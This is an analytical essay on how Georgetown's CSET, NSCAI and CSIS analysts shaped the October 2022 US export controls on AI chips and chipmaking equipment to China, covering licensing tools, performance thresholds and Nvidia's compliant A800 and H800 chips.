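# Think tank analysis behind the October 2022 US chip export controls on China

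## The October 2022 rules and the analysts involved

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make advanced chips. The restrictions are often called the October 7 rules. Several officials who worked on them had earlier argued for such controls at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Within days, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which explains how the parts of the policy fit together.

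The October 2022 rules were a large change in US policy. Until 2018, the United States let firms throughout the chip supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Some chip technologies needed permission, but the government approved most applications, as CSET reported in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*.

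### What the rules restricted

The best-known part of the rules concerns AI chips, which are built to do AI calculations far more efficiently than general-purpose chips. Sending China a chip above a set performance level, or a computer containing one, requires permission from BIS. Many components bound for a Chinese supercomputer also require permission. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second (or 200 quadrillion at lower precision) in a space of 41,600 cubic feet, about 1,180 cubic metres.

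A second set of restrictions concerns China's ability to make such chips itself. BIS put certain advanced chipmaking machines under control for all of China. It also restricted nearly everything else, down to ordinary supplies under US jurisdiction, when the goods are for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS drew the line at three kinds of product:

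- processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer)
- working memory, known as DRAM, at 18 nanometres or less
- storage memory, known as NAND flash, with 128 layers or more

Parts that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment need permission too.

The rules also require US citizens and companies to get permission before helping a Chinese factory make chips beyond those limits. This includes work such as servicing a machine, even if the machine itself falls outside US export law.

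BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the rules. In the legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar jamming, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that it was using AI to track its own citizens. BIS explained that it could not limit the controls to the Chinese military because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its military, under which an American supplier often cannot tell where a product will end up. Earlier restrictions on US persons generally applied only if the person knew that the work served a forbidden purpose, but the new ones apply to work on advanced chips even when nobody can determine the purpose. Much of the official case for broad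 controls depends on this uncertainty about end use, and the stated reasons would support much narrower controls if the United States could reliably separate military buyers from civilian ones.

Less than a week later, at a public briefing on October 13, BIS linked the rules to a September speech by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Sullivan had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. That goal concerns relative position and is not obviously the same as denying China particular weapons.

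### The legal tools

The rules work mainly through licences, which are BIS's permission for particular transactions. The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS treats applications. For most sales under the October 7 rules, BIS adopted a presumption of denial, so it refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. Allen therefore called the chip controls a licence requirement in law and a ban in practice. BIS makes an exception for chip factories in China that belong to companies from the United States or a set of mostly allied countries. It judges their applications case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans. South Korean firms with large factories in China had the most obvious interest in this exception. BIS expected about 1,700 extra applications a year, some 1,600 of them for chips and computers.

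A country-wide control requires a licence for exports to any buyer in a country, whatever the purpose. The October 7 rules control AI chips this way. An end-use control covers a purpose, such as building a supercomputer. An end-user control covers particular buyers, mainly through the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. A committee drawn from several departments can add names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them. The October 7 rules tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and the National University of Defense Technology. The university had used American processors in supercomputers that US officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

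The controls would accomplish little if buyers could get the same chips from Taiwan or South Korea, so the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with US technology. For example, selling a Taiwanese-made AI chip to a customer in China requires a US licence if the seller knows the chip is going to China and an essential machine in the factory is a product of certain US technology. As Allen pointed out, every advanced chip factory in the world depends on US equipment, so the rule reaches almost any possible supplier. BIS wrote separate versions of the rule for advanced chips, supercomputers and the 28 listed organisations.

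### The Huawei precedent

BIS had learned to use these tools together on one company. In May 2019, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States to the list, with a presumption of denial. The listing did not stop Huawei from designing chips with American software and having factories abroad make them on American equipment, because the finished chips did not count as US exports. Allen later told The Wire China, a business news magazine, that the first Huawei controls were "a humbling experience" for the Trump administration, which had promised that they would do far more harm than they did.

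A year later, BIS closed the loophole by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad to Huawei's designs with US equipment. *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, a May 2020 Department of Commerce announcement, describes the change. The United States could now stop Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading contract chipmaker, from supplying Huawei. The Trump administration also put China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales by ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

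By the time Joe Biden took office, the government had a tested legal method and had begun to target Chinese chipmaking. The controls still applied mostly to individual companies. In 2022 the government applied the method to a whole country and a class of technology.

### The institutions and their funders

CSET began in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. The foundation's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists two more grants from 2021, which bring the total to about $102 million. Other donors have given much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million in March 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity, and CSET's *Funding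 Policy* places Open Philanthropy alone in its top band of donors. The smaller donors on that list include Google.org, Microsoft and Nvidia, the company that lost most from the chip controls, in the band below $15,000. CSET says it does not advocate for policies, though its publications may assess which actions would promote security.

In its 2019 explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that national security policymakers were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. It hoped that CSET would give them better advice. Three years later, former CSET staff were helping to write a policy that Sullivan described as keeping the largest possible lead. A reader of the grant page would not have predicted the controls, but the controls do not necessarily contradict the foundation's reasoning. Someone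 could favour them in the belief that a lead would leave more room for caution.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Federal agencies lent it staff and resources, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member, according to NSCAI's list of commissioners. Its final report of 2021, about 750 pages long, recommended export controls on China among many other measures. In *Technology Protection* (2021), the part of the report on export controls, the commission asked the president to adopt the principle that controls would not replace investment and innovation at home.

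CSIS is older and broader than either, and takes no policy positions of its own. Allen's report acknowledges support from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

### From the think tanks to the White House

In September 2025, The Wire China published the fullest public account of how the rules came about, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. Its reporters found that by 2021 Matheny had joined the Biden administration, along with three CSET authors, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, and Chris McGuire, who had worked on research at NSCAI. They took posts at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and at the White House science office. Khan's route is the easiest to confirm. According to *Saif Khan*, a profile from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank where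 he later became a fellow, he went from CSET to the National Security Council to work on chips and AI, and also served as the Commerce Secretary's main adviser on AI.

The Wire China reports that during the presidential transition this group was told to start work on export controls for chipmaking equipment, which had been CSET's main focus. The plan later expanded to include controls on AI chips themselves and the use of the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign firms from filling the gap. Several former officials named Chhabra as a key architect who brought the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments into agreement. One former Commerce official said that the team used existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

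The plan was well advanced by the end of 2021. Two people recalled Sullivan asking at a Christmas party why, if the United States was going to use the foreign direct product rule against China, it should not do the same to Russia. The United States did so in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of chipmaking equipment, moved slowly for months. Nvidia was about to start full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August, after a visit by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, added to the urgency. That month the government told Nvidia privately that it now needed licences to export its two leading AI chips to China.

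BIS issued the full rules in October without an agreement with the allies. It said in its announcement that it had "briefed and consulted" them, while Allen called the policy "fundamentally unilateral." Both descriptions seem accurate. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said in October that the United States had been willing to go alone "as a down payment" while talks continued. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow at the end of January 2023.

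### How much the think tanks mattered

Allen told The Wire China that CSET and NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through the possible policies. He was comparing only outside institutions, so his remark doesn't show how much any of them mattered compared with people already in government. "Outside" is also a loose description of NSCAI, which Congress set up and agencies helped to staff. The two bodies were not independent of each other, since Matheny led CSET and sat on NSCAI. Allen was also connected to NSCAI, because its chairman's organisation had paid for the 2022 report. There is no sign that this influenced his remark, but he was speaking from within a fairly small circle of people.

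The better evidence of think tank influence is that Khan and Chhabra had co-written papers calling for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and then worked on those controls in office. BIS, citing urgency, issued the rules without first asking for public comment, so think tank ideas could shape the text in advance only through private advice or through staff like them. Biden's instructions also left them a good deal of room to decide which machines and chips to control. Former officials remember him asking for narrow, "surgical" controls, but also telling the team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China generally.

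Still, the Huawei case makes it hard to credit the think tanks with the whole idea. McGuire himself divides the credit between analysts, who saw that the chip supply chain had a chokepoint (a necessary input available from only a few firms or countries), and the Trump administration, which showed that the law could exploit it. The pressure on SMIC and ASML suggests some further tightening was likely under any president. The decision to act before the allies had agreed, which greatly affected how the policy worked, owed more to Nvidia's production schedule and the slow negotiations than to papers that had urged allied action.

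Sullivan backed the plan from early on, and an administration that already wanted tougher chip controls would naturally hire people who had written in favour of them. In that case, the papers may have mattered partly because they helped the analysts get hired, and the hiring is as much evidence of what the new leadership already wanted as of what CSET persuaded it to do. The public record contains no good evidence for telling these two possibilities apart.

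The record consists largely of officials' memories. Those who spoke in 2025 were describing a policy they had made or helped to run, at a time when the second Trump administration was allowing some chip sales to China again. Sullivan and Khan both used their interviews to argue for keeping strong controls. They had reason to remember a deliberate plan, and perhaps to forget the improvised parts, so their accounts are less reliable on whose idea the controls were than on job moves and dates. CSET and NSCAI very probably influenced the design of the controls through the people they supplied and the work those people had already done. The evidence is much weaker that the United States would not have imposed broad chip controls without them.

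## CSET's case for controlling chipmaking equipment first

Between January 2019 and January 2021, before several of its authors moved into government, CSET published a run of papers on how to restrict China's access to advanced chips. They advised the United States to start with the machines that make chips and to leave most sales of finished chips alone. The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI needs advanced chips, because anything older or less specialised costs far too much to run.
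2. Making advanced chips takes machines that only a few countries sell, nearly all of them US allies.
3. China cannot build its own versions of those machines soon.
4. Without the machines, China must keep importing advanced chips, and the sellers can refuse the buyers they worry about.

On this view, the United States benefits from selling chips to China. If China can buy good chips abroad, it has less reason to make its own, and the United States can still refuse to sell to particular weapons laboratories or police agencies.

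### Why AI needs the newest chips

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made the technical case in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, which CSET published in April 2020. An AI chip does many identical calculations at once. It also works with less precise numbers, which takes fewer transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating), and some designs hold a whole AI algorithm on the chip to save time fetching data. Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors. They calculated that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of improvement in general-purpose chips from shrinking transistors.

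Khan (2020) divided the cost advantage into two parts in a companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*. State-of-the-art manufacturing, which Khan defined as producing transistors of 16 nanometres or smaller, makes a chip at least 10 times as cost-effective over three years of use, partly because smaller transistors use less power. Designing the chip for AI multiplies cost-effectiveness by another 10 to 1,000 when training AI systems, so the combined advantage is 100 to 10,000 times. Factories able to make such AI chips had 8.5% of the world's chipmaking capacity.

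These cost ratios are good evidence that a company spending tens of millions of dollars to train one AI system could not compete using old chips. They matter less to an army that needs a modest number of chips for a missile and will pay ten times the price. In a longer paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) noted that the US Defense Department buys less than 1% of the world's chips, and thought the Chinese military was unlikely to buy much more. He also wanted to keep controls on slow machines that can produce chips in small batches, with military chips in mind. CSET's papers often list hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons alongside AI as reasons for the controls, but the cost argument is much stronger for AI.

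### The machines and who sells them

Few companies can afford to make the newest chips. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 chipmakers with existing or planned factories at 180 nanometres or below, the standard of 1999, but only three at 5 nanometres: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion, and machines made up as much as 80% of that (an industry association put it at 57%). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single Taiwanese company still made almost all AI chips in November 2026.

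The machines come from even fewer places. Khan and Flynn reported that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the equipment market and China about 2%. They took the 90% figure from a 2016 US government report and worked out the 2% figure from Chinese companies' accounts. Both are rough, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. A factory also needs dozens of types of machine. Chinese firms made only some of them, and most of those were too outdated for advanced production.

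CSET cared most about photolithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified it as a key constraint on China at 45 nanometres and below. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the photolithography machines that print the smallest features. ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon make immersion scanners, an older type that factories use from about 45 nanometres down to 7.

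By early 2020 the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China. That was not enough for CSET's purposes, because Khan and Flynn expected China to get as far as 7 nanometres without EUV, well within what Khan counted as state of the art. Their argument therefore depended on restricting immersion scanners, which governments usually approved for export. Khan and Flynn made ending those approvals their highest priority.

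### How hard the machines are to copy

Khan and Flynn gave four reasons why China would struggle to build chipmaking equipment itself: central planners spend money badly, the technology is very complex, the established firms have a long head start, and China has too few experienced engineers. SMIC had caught up partly by hiring perhaps a thousand people from Taiwan's chip industry, but Taiwan has no sizable equipment industry. The people who know how to build these machines are mostly American, Japanese or Dutch, and export controls would make it illegal for them to take that knowledge to China.

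In its summary of Khan's 2019 paper, CSET judged that China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade. Khan later wrote that EUV would take China at least ten years and that it might never succeed. ASML had taken a decade to go from its first EUV sale in 2010 to a machine fit for mass production. Khan was less sure about older machines. A Shanghai company, SMEE, planned to introduce an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips, though he expected it to be less than a third as fast as the leading models.

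The controls on chipmaking equipment in place by 2019 were too lenient to show how China would respond to strict ones, which weakens one piece of CSET's evidence. In a letter to BIS, Matheny (2019) pointed out that these controls had not led China to make its own equipment. But officials rarely refused a licence, and Chinese factories could usually buy machines a generation or two behind the best. The factories therefore had little reason to take a chance on a local supplier, and the state had little reason to fund one. Of the first $12.7 billion that one Chinese state fund spent on chips, 65% went to factories and 8% to equipment and materials.

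Critics now say that strict controls have had the effect Matheny thought unlikely. A November 2024 report, which The Republic of Agora (2024) reposted, argues that US restrictions greatly accelerated China's efforts to replace American machines with its own and those of other countries. But CSET's forecast was about whether such efforts would succeed, and it has held up better on that point. IFP, where Khan is now a fellow, puts China's 2025 AI chip output at 1–4% of US production and attributes this to manufacturing bottlenecks.

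### From a letter to a plan

Matheny sent the letter on January 10, 2019. Congress had told the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies, and BIS had asked for comments. Matheny advised against controlling AI software, which is easy to copy and hard to define in law, and called AI chips "not currently desirable points of export control." He recommended controlling chipmaking equipment instead, which is expensive, fragile and too large to smuggle easily.

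A year later, Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) kept most of this but added that controls on AI chips could work only if controls on equipment came early. In April 2020, he and Khan proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands adopt a presumption of denial for export licences covering machines that can make chips at 45 nanometres or below.

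*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from January 2021, turned the idea into a sequence of decisions. Khan wanted governments first to slow the growth of China's chip factories by withholding machines, then possibly the materials and design software that those factories depend on. If that was impossible or failed, they should try to slow China's chip designers instead, though he warned that this could hurt American software firms and that piracy might make it ineffective. Once either approach had left China dependent on imported chips, governments should restrict exports for particular uses and users.

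He also compared four possible limits. The table's second column gives the cost of chips just outside each limit, relative to the best chips of the time.

| Machines restricted for chips at | Cost of chips outside the limit | Projected Chinese spending on these machines, 2021 | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderate in the near term, since China already had many such factories |
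| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | High in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | High in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Under 2 times | None | Lasting, but perhaps too small to matter |

Khan called 45 nanometres the boldest option and thought 28 or 16 would stay effective for longer. In October 2022, BIS chose 16 or 14 nanometres for processors, which was closer to this paper than to the one he had written with Flynn nine months before it. Khan also suggested that the United States offer to drop the stricter versions of the controls if China ended its chip subsidies.

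### How much capacity China would lose

Khan and Flynn estimated that their controls would cut Chinese firms' share of world chip factory capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, measured in silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips. They also measured capacity by the number of transistors each factory could put on its wafers, which gives far more weight to advanced factories. By that measure, China's share would fall from 3.0% to 0.2%, which they said would effectively end its hopes of competing in advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

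Both results show what Chinese firms would have left if they lost all their capacity at 45 nanometres and below. Khan and Flynn did not model how likely that loss was or how long it would take. To get there, they had to assume several things:

- The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refuse licences, and a few other countries join them for certain machines.
- Chinese factories cannot keep their existing machines running once foreign companies stop repairing them.
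- Chinese firms do not develop adequate replacements in the meantime.
- Every factory makes only the smallest transistors it can, including those it merely plans to make.

They admitted that the last assumption was a simplification, and that much of SMIC's 14-nanometre capacity was still only a goal. China's true starting point was probably below 3.0%.

The assumption about repairs matters more. Khan and Flynn supported it with the case of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker that the United States put under strict controls in 2018. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff at once, and the company halted work at a new $6 billion factory. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing and starting up its machines, which is when a factory most needs its suppliers. The case is good evidence that controls can stop a new factory, but much weaker evidence that they can close one whose engineers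 have run it for years. By January 2021, Khan was describing the loss of existing capacity as a more speculative effect and noting that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines.

The headline figures also depend on ownership, because they leave out factories in China that belong to foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC. With those factories included, China had 22.6% of the world's wafer capacity and 6.1% of its transistor capacity. Controls that spared US, Taiwanese and South Korean factories would leave 18.0% and 3.3%, so more than half of the advanced capacity on Chinese soil would remain. Khan and Flynn called the choice of whether to spare foreign factories difficult. They suggested supplying existing ones, but not upgrades or new factories, as long as the owners obeyed the controls on chips. The 0.2% figure is best read as the most the policy could achieve against Chinese-owned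 firms.

### Why CSET wanted chip sales to continue

CSET objected that broad chip controls would cause import substitution, in which a country replaces imports it can no longer buy with domestic goods. When Chinese buyers can't get American chips, they have to turn to other suppliers, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers they could not have won in open competition. American firms lose income that pays for research. The United States also can no longer threaten to cut off supplies, because it has already done so.

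Khan wrote that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on US and allied chips, while the Chinese state gave its industry about $15 billion in subsidies. The comparison somewhat favors his argument, because many of those chips leave China again inside phones and computers. One estimate in his endnotes puts the chips China consumes itself at under $100 billion a year. Even so, a ban that shifted a fifth of that spending to Chinese firms would bring them more money than the subsidies did. Khan also warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry.

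Flynn wanted equipment controls in place before chip controls. Khan and Flynn went slightly further in an endnote to their joint paper, writing that chip controls might be inadvisable until the equipment controls had succeeded in limiting China's capacity, which could take years. BIS imposed both kinds of controls on the same day.

None of them wanted unrestricted sales. Khan proposed denying chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing organisations, human rights violators and anyone collaborating with the military. He wanted sellers of AI chips to report who was buying them and how many, so that governments could cut off buyers who were developing AI for military purposes, or so carelessly that others might feel pressure to neglect safety too. He considered the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful way to do this. He also wanted cloud companies to vet large customers,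 because Chinese buyers could otherwise rent chips they couldn't import. His proposal included many of the mechanisms later used in the October 7 rules, but applied them to a much narrower list of targets.

The import substitution argument is still in use. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes it in ITIF (2025) against restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US rules. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* also accepts that cutting Chinese firms off from foreign suppliers gives them an incentive to make chips at home. CSET would have agreed about the incentive, but it claimed that firms also need the means to make chips, and that equipment controls take those means away. Someone who accepts this claim can support a chip ban today and still think a ban in 2019 would have been a mistake.

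### The Xeon ban

CSET's main example of import substitution was a ban on sales of Intel's Xeon processor to Chinese supercomputing centres. China then built the Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer for two years, around a processor of its own design. Matheny and Flynn both wrote that Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars and that the Chinese processor industry gained about as much, along with valuable experience.

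Both also date the ban to 2016, but it must have come in early 2015. They cite an April 2015 article about the sales Intel had lost. They also write that the TaihuLight, whose speed was in the news in June 2016, became the fastest computer less than a year and a half after the ban.

The correction weakens the example. If engineers had started after the ban, they would have had less than 18 months to design a processor, have it made and build a record-breaking computer around it. They had probably started earlier, especially as the Chinese government had published a plan for its domestic chip industry in 2014. The ban may have given the processor a big customer without being the reason it was developed. It is also unusually easy to substitute domestic chips in a state supercomputer, because the government pays and specialists can write new software for it. Most commercial buyers need chips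 that run the software they already have.

Flynn found one source naming SMIC as the maker of the new processor, though he said the manufacturer was uncertain. SMIC had imported many of its machines from the United States under a programme that let it skip the usual licence reviews. If SMIC did make the processor, this supports CSET's case, because the United States had stopped selling China the chip while selling it the tools to make a replacement.

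Allen drew a different lesson in his 2022 report, because banned Xeon chips still reached a Chinese military university through shell companies. The two accounts are compatible, since some buyers may have switched to Chinese processors while others evaded the ban. But CSET's account supports controlling equipment before chips, while Allen's supports a country-wide control on chips, under which every buyer in China, including a shell company, needs a licence.

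Allen's version also raises a problem for CSET's final premise, because dependence on imports gives the United States leverage over the Chinese military only if sellers can tell when the military is buying. Khan's reporting requirements would have helped with large orders from known firms, but much less with a front company buying a few hundred chips, a problem he says little about in his brief.

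### What the plan asked of allies and equipment makers

The United States does not make the photolithography scanners that CSET most wanted to restrict, so the plan depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Khan argued that all the producing countries should apply a control together, or none should. He cited the American satellite industry, which had lost customers to foreign rivals after the United States restricted exports alone. The first Huawei controls had also failed. The trade economist Chad Bown wrote in *The Missing Chips* (2021) that this was inevitable because Huawei could replace American chips with good ones from elsewhere.

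The allies had reason to hesitate because, by Khan's figures, China provided 15% of ASML's revenue and 28% of Nikon's. CSET conceded in a summary of its chip research that coordination might be difficult, and it expected Taiwan to be especially reluctant to restrict chips. If the Dutch refused, Khan proposed that the United States and Japan restrict other machines instead, such as those that etch silicon or inspect it for faults. He expected this to work for a shorter time, because China's equipment makers were most promising in those areas. He also thought the United States could win over the Dutch and Japanese by restricting its own machines while asking them to restrict theirs. BIS did roughly that in October 2022, though without waiting for their agreement.

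To reassure equipment makers, CSET argued that they would lose little in the long run. It reasoned that global demand for chips would be the same wherever the factories stood, so companies outside China would build the factories that China could not and buy the machines. Khan estimated the temporary loss from a ban at 45 nanometres. He took projected Chinese spending of $13.2 billion a year on factory equipment, the three countries' 94% share of it and a gross margin of 45%. He assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years, roughly the time new factories elsewhere would need to make up the orders. The resulting loss was $11.2 billion for all machines and $8.2 billion for those in the restricted range. For a ban at 16 nanometres, it was only $920 million. He proposed that governments cover the loss with research funding.

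The estimate leaves out Chinese subsidies, which Khan acknowledged were leading factories to buy more machines than they otherwise would. Factories in places such as Arizona or Taiwan would not make up for the loss of those extra sales. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that Chinese equipment makers, with a protected market at home, would eventually take business from the established firms.

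The reassurance also depended on CSET's advice about chips, because new factories outside China would replace the missing Chinese ones only if they could sell to Chinese customers. Banning both the machines and the chips would remove some of the demand that was supposed to make up for equipment makers' lost sales. The October 7 rules did this for the most powerful AI chips. Those were a small share of all chips, so the direct cost to equipment makers was probably modest, but it would grow as the United States banned more types of chips.

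## Gregory Allen's explanation of the rules and how it has held up

CSET had warned that a broad ban on American chips would help Chinese chipmakers. Others made the same objection in September 2022, after news that Nvidia and AMD now needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. Gregory Allen wrote *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* partly to answer them. He ran CSIS's work on AI governance and had earlier spent three years at the Defense Department's AI centre.

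Allen described the objection that Chinese chip designers could not catch up with Nvidia because its better chips left them with too few customers. On this view, a ban would free them from that problem, though Chinese AI companies would suffer for a while.

Nvidia's software made the risk greater. One brokerage estimated that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China, which Allen attributed largely to CUDA, the software platform most AI programmers rely on. Switching from CUDA means solving many hard problems that Nvidia has already solved. A ban would give Chinese companies a reason to do that work together, and the result might also compete with Nvidia in other countries.

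Allen agreed with this reasoning and thought a ban on chip sales alone would make no sense. But he argued that the October 7 rules added three more measures, which would stop Chinese designers from using the business from their new customers to develop better chips.

### How the four measures fit together

A Chinese AI company that couldn't buy from Nvidia would turn to a Chinese chip designer. Designers need design software to lay out tens of billions of transistors, and the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, do most of their work in the United States. Allen described the second measure as cutting off this software. But a designer could pirate the software or keep using old copies, so the measure works mainly by restricting chip factories. Under the foreign direct product rule, any factory abroad needs a US licence to make a chip above the performance threshold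 for a Chinese designer.

That leaves factories inside China, which the third measure cuts off from the machines they need. Allen expected that some advanced factories might also have to slow down or stop without American engineers and spare parts.

Because China could respond by building its own machines, the fourth measure withholds American components from Chinese equipment makers. BIS's public briefing on the rules, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), described this control as covering every item under US export jurisdiction. Allen thought the American advantage would last longest here, because China would have to repeat seven decades of work.

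Allen also described the route still open to China, which was to design the chips domestically, pirate older software and make the chips on older machines. He noted that Huawei was already planning something like this. Since some Chinese designers were not far behind Nvidia and software is easy to copy, the controls have to rely mainly on restricting machines and components, as in CSET's plan.

### The chip threshold and the A800

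Allen gave the threshold for AI chips as 300 trillion operations a second and a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second. The legal formula is slightly more general. BIS required a licence for any chip that met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, is 4,800 or more
- it can exchange data with other chips, leaving aside working memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes a second or more

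An AI chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying each count by the number of bits gives roughly the same score for both. Allen's figure of 300 is for 16-bit operations (300 × 16 = 4,800). If the scores differ, the highest one counts. BIS excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* lists 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a score of 4,992, which is 4% above the limit. The chip's main connection runs at 600 gigabytes a second, so the A100 only just met both conditions.

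Allen explained that the connection-speed threshold limited the rule to chips for data centres, where thousands of processors work together, and spared powerful chips for single machines such as game consoles. But because the rule covered only chips that met both speed thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by lowering just one of the speeds. A month after the rules came out, the company confirmed that it was offering a new chip in China, the A800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A800 kept the A100's processing speed but had a slower connection, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* gives as 400 gigabytes a second.

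| Chip | Speed × bits | Connection, GB/s | Licence needed under October 2022 rules | Licence needed under October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |

### Whether a fixed threshold widened the gap

One of Allen's strongest claims was that the controls would have a greater effect every year. He wrote that the administration intended to hold the threshold constant, so that China would stay at the same level while chips elsewhere improved. He did not say how he knew this, and Kendler said in the briefing only that BIS regularly reviews its controls.

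The formula itself undercut the claim, because it set no limit on processing speed for a chip with a slow enough connection. Nvidia later sold China the H800, a version of its newer and faster H100 with a slower connection. For about a year, Chinese buyers could legally upgrade to the latest generation of processors, giving up only some of the speed at which the chips exchanged data.

The best-known Chinese AI models of early 2025 were built using chips that this gap allowed Nvidia to sell to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It then built R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, on top of V3. DeepSeek's success shows that good engineers can get around a slow connection between chips, which the 2022 formula had treated as a serious handicap. It is poor evidence that Chinese companies can do without Nvidia, since the H800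 is an Nvidia chip.

BIS reached a similar view in October 2023, when it wrote that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. It dropped the connection speed from the formula. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92.

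The density test stops buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Three chips that score 1,600 each can do as many calculations as one that scores 4,800, and the revised rule covers them if each is smaller than about 270 square millimetres. Sellers of chips somewhat below these limits must notify BIS, which then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

In CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher argue that BIS made two errors in the 2022 formula. It underestimated what a company could do with large numbers of weaker chips, and it relied too heavily on the connection limit. They add that a manufacturer could understate a chip's connection speed, or let the buyer raise it after the sale. The 2022 text already addressed later increases, because it covered chips that anyone could program to reach 600 gigabytes a second. Understatement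 was a more realistic risk, since BIS took the speed from the manufacturer's own manuals and brochures. Nvidia needed neither method for the A800, which it openly said met the government's test.

After BIS took eleven months to control the A800, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Allen was right that BIS would not raise the threshold as chips improved, at least under Biden. His prediction of a growing gap fits the period after October 2023 much better than the year before it. The prediction also depended on later administrations keeping the policy, but the second Trump administration has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China.

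### Huawei's phone and the aim of degrading Chinese chipmaking

Allen also claimed that the United States was trying to "actively degrade" China's technology below its existing level. Earlier policy had tried to keep China about two generations behind. Allen inferred the new aim from the limits on older machines and repairs, which make little sense if the only purpose is to slow future progress. He wrote that the United States was trying to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line and the memory maker YMTC's most advanced factories out of business. SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel.

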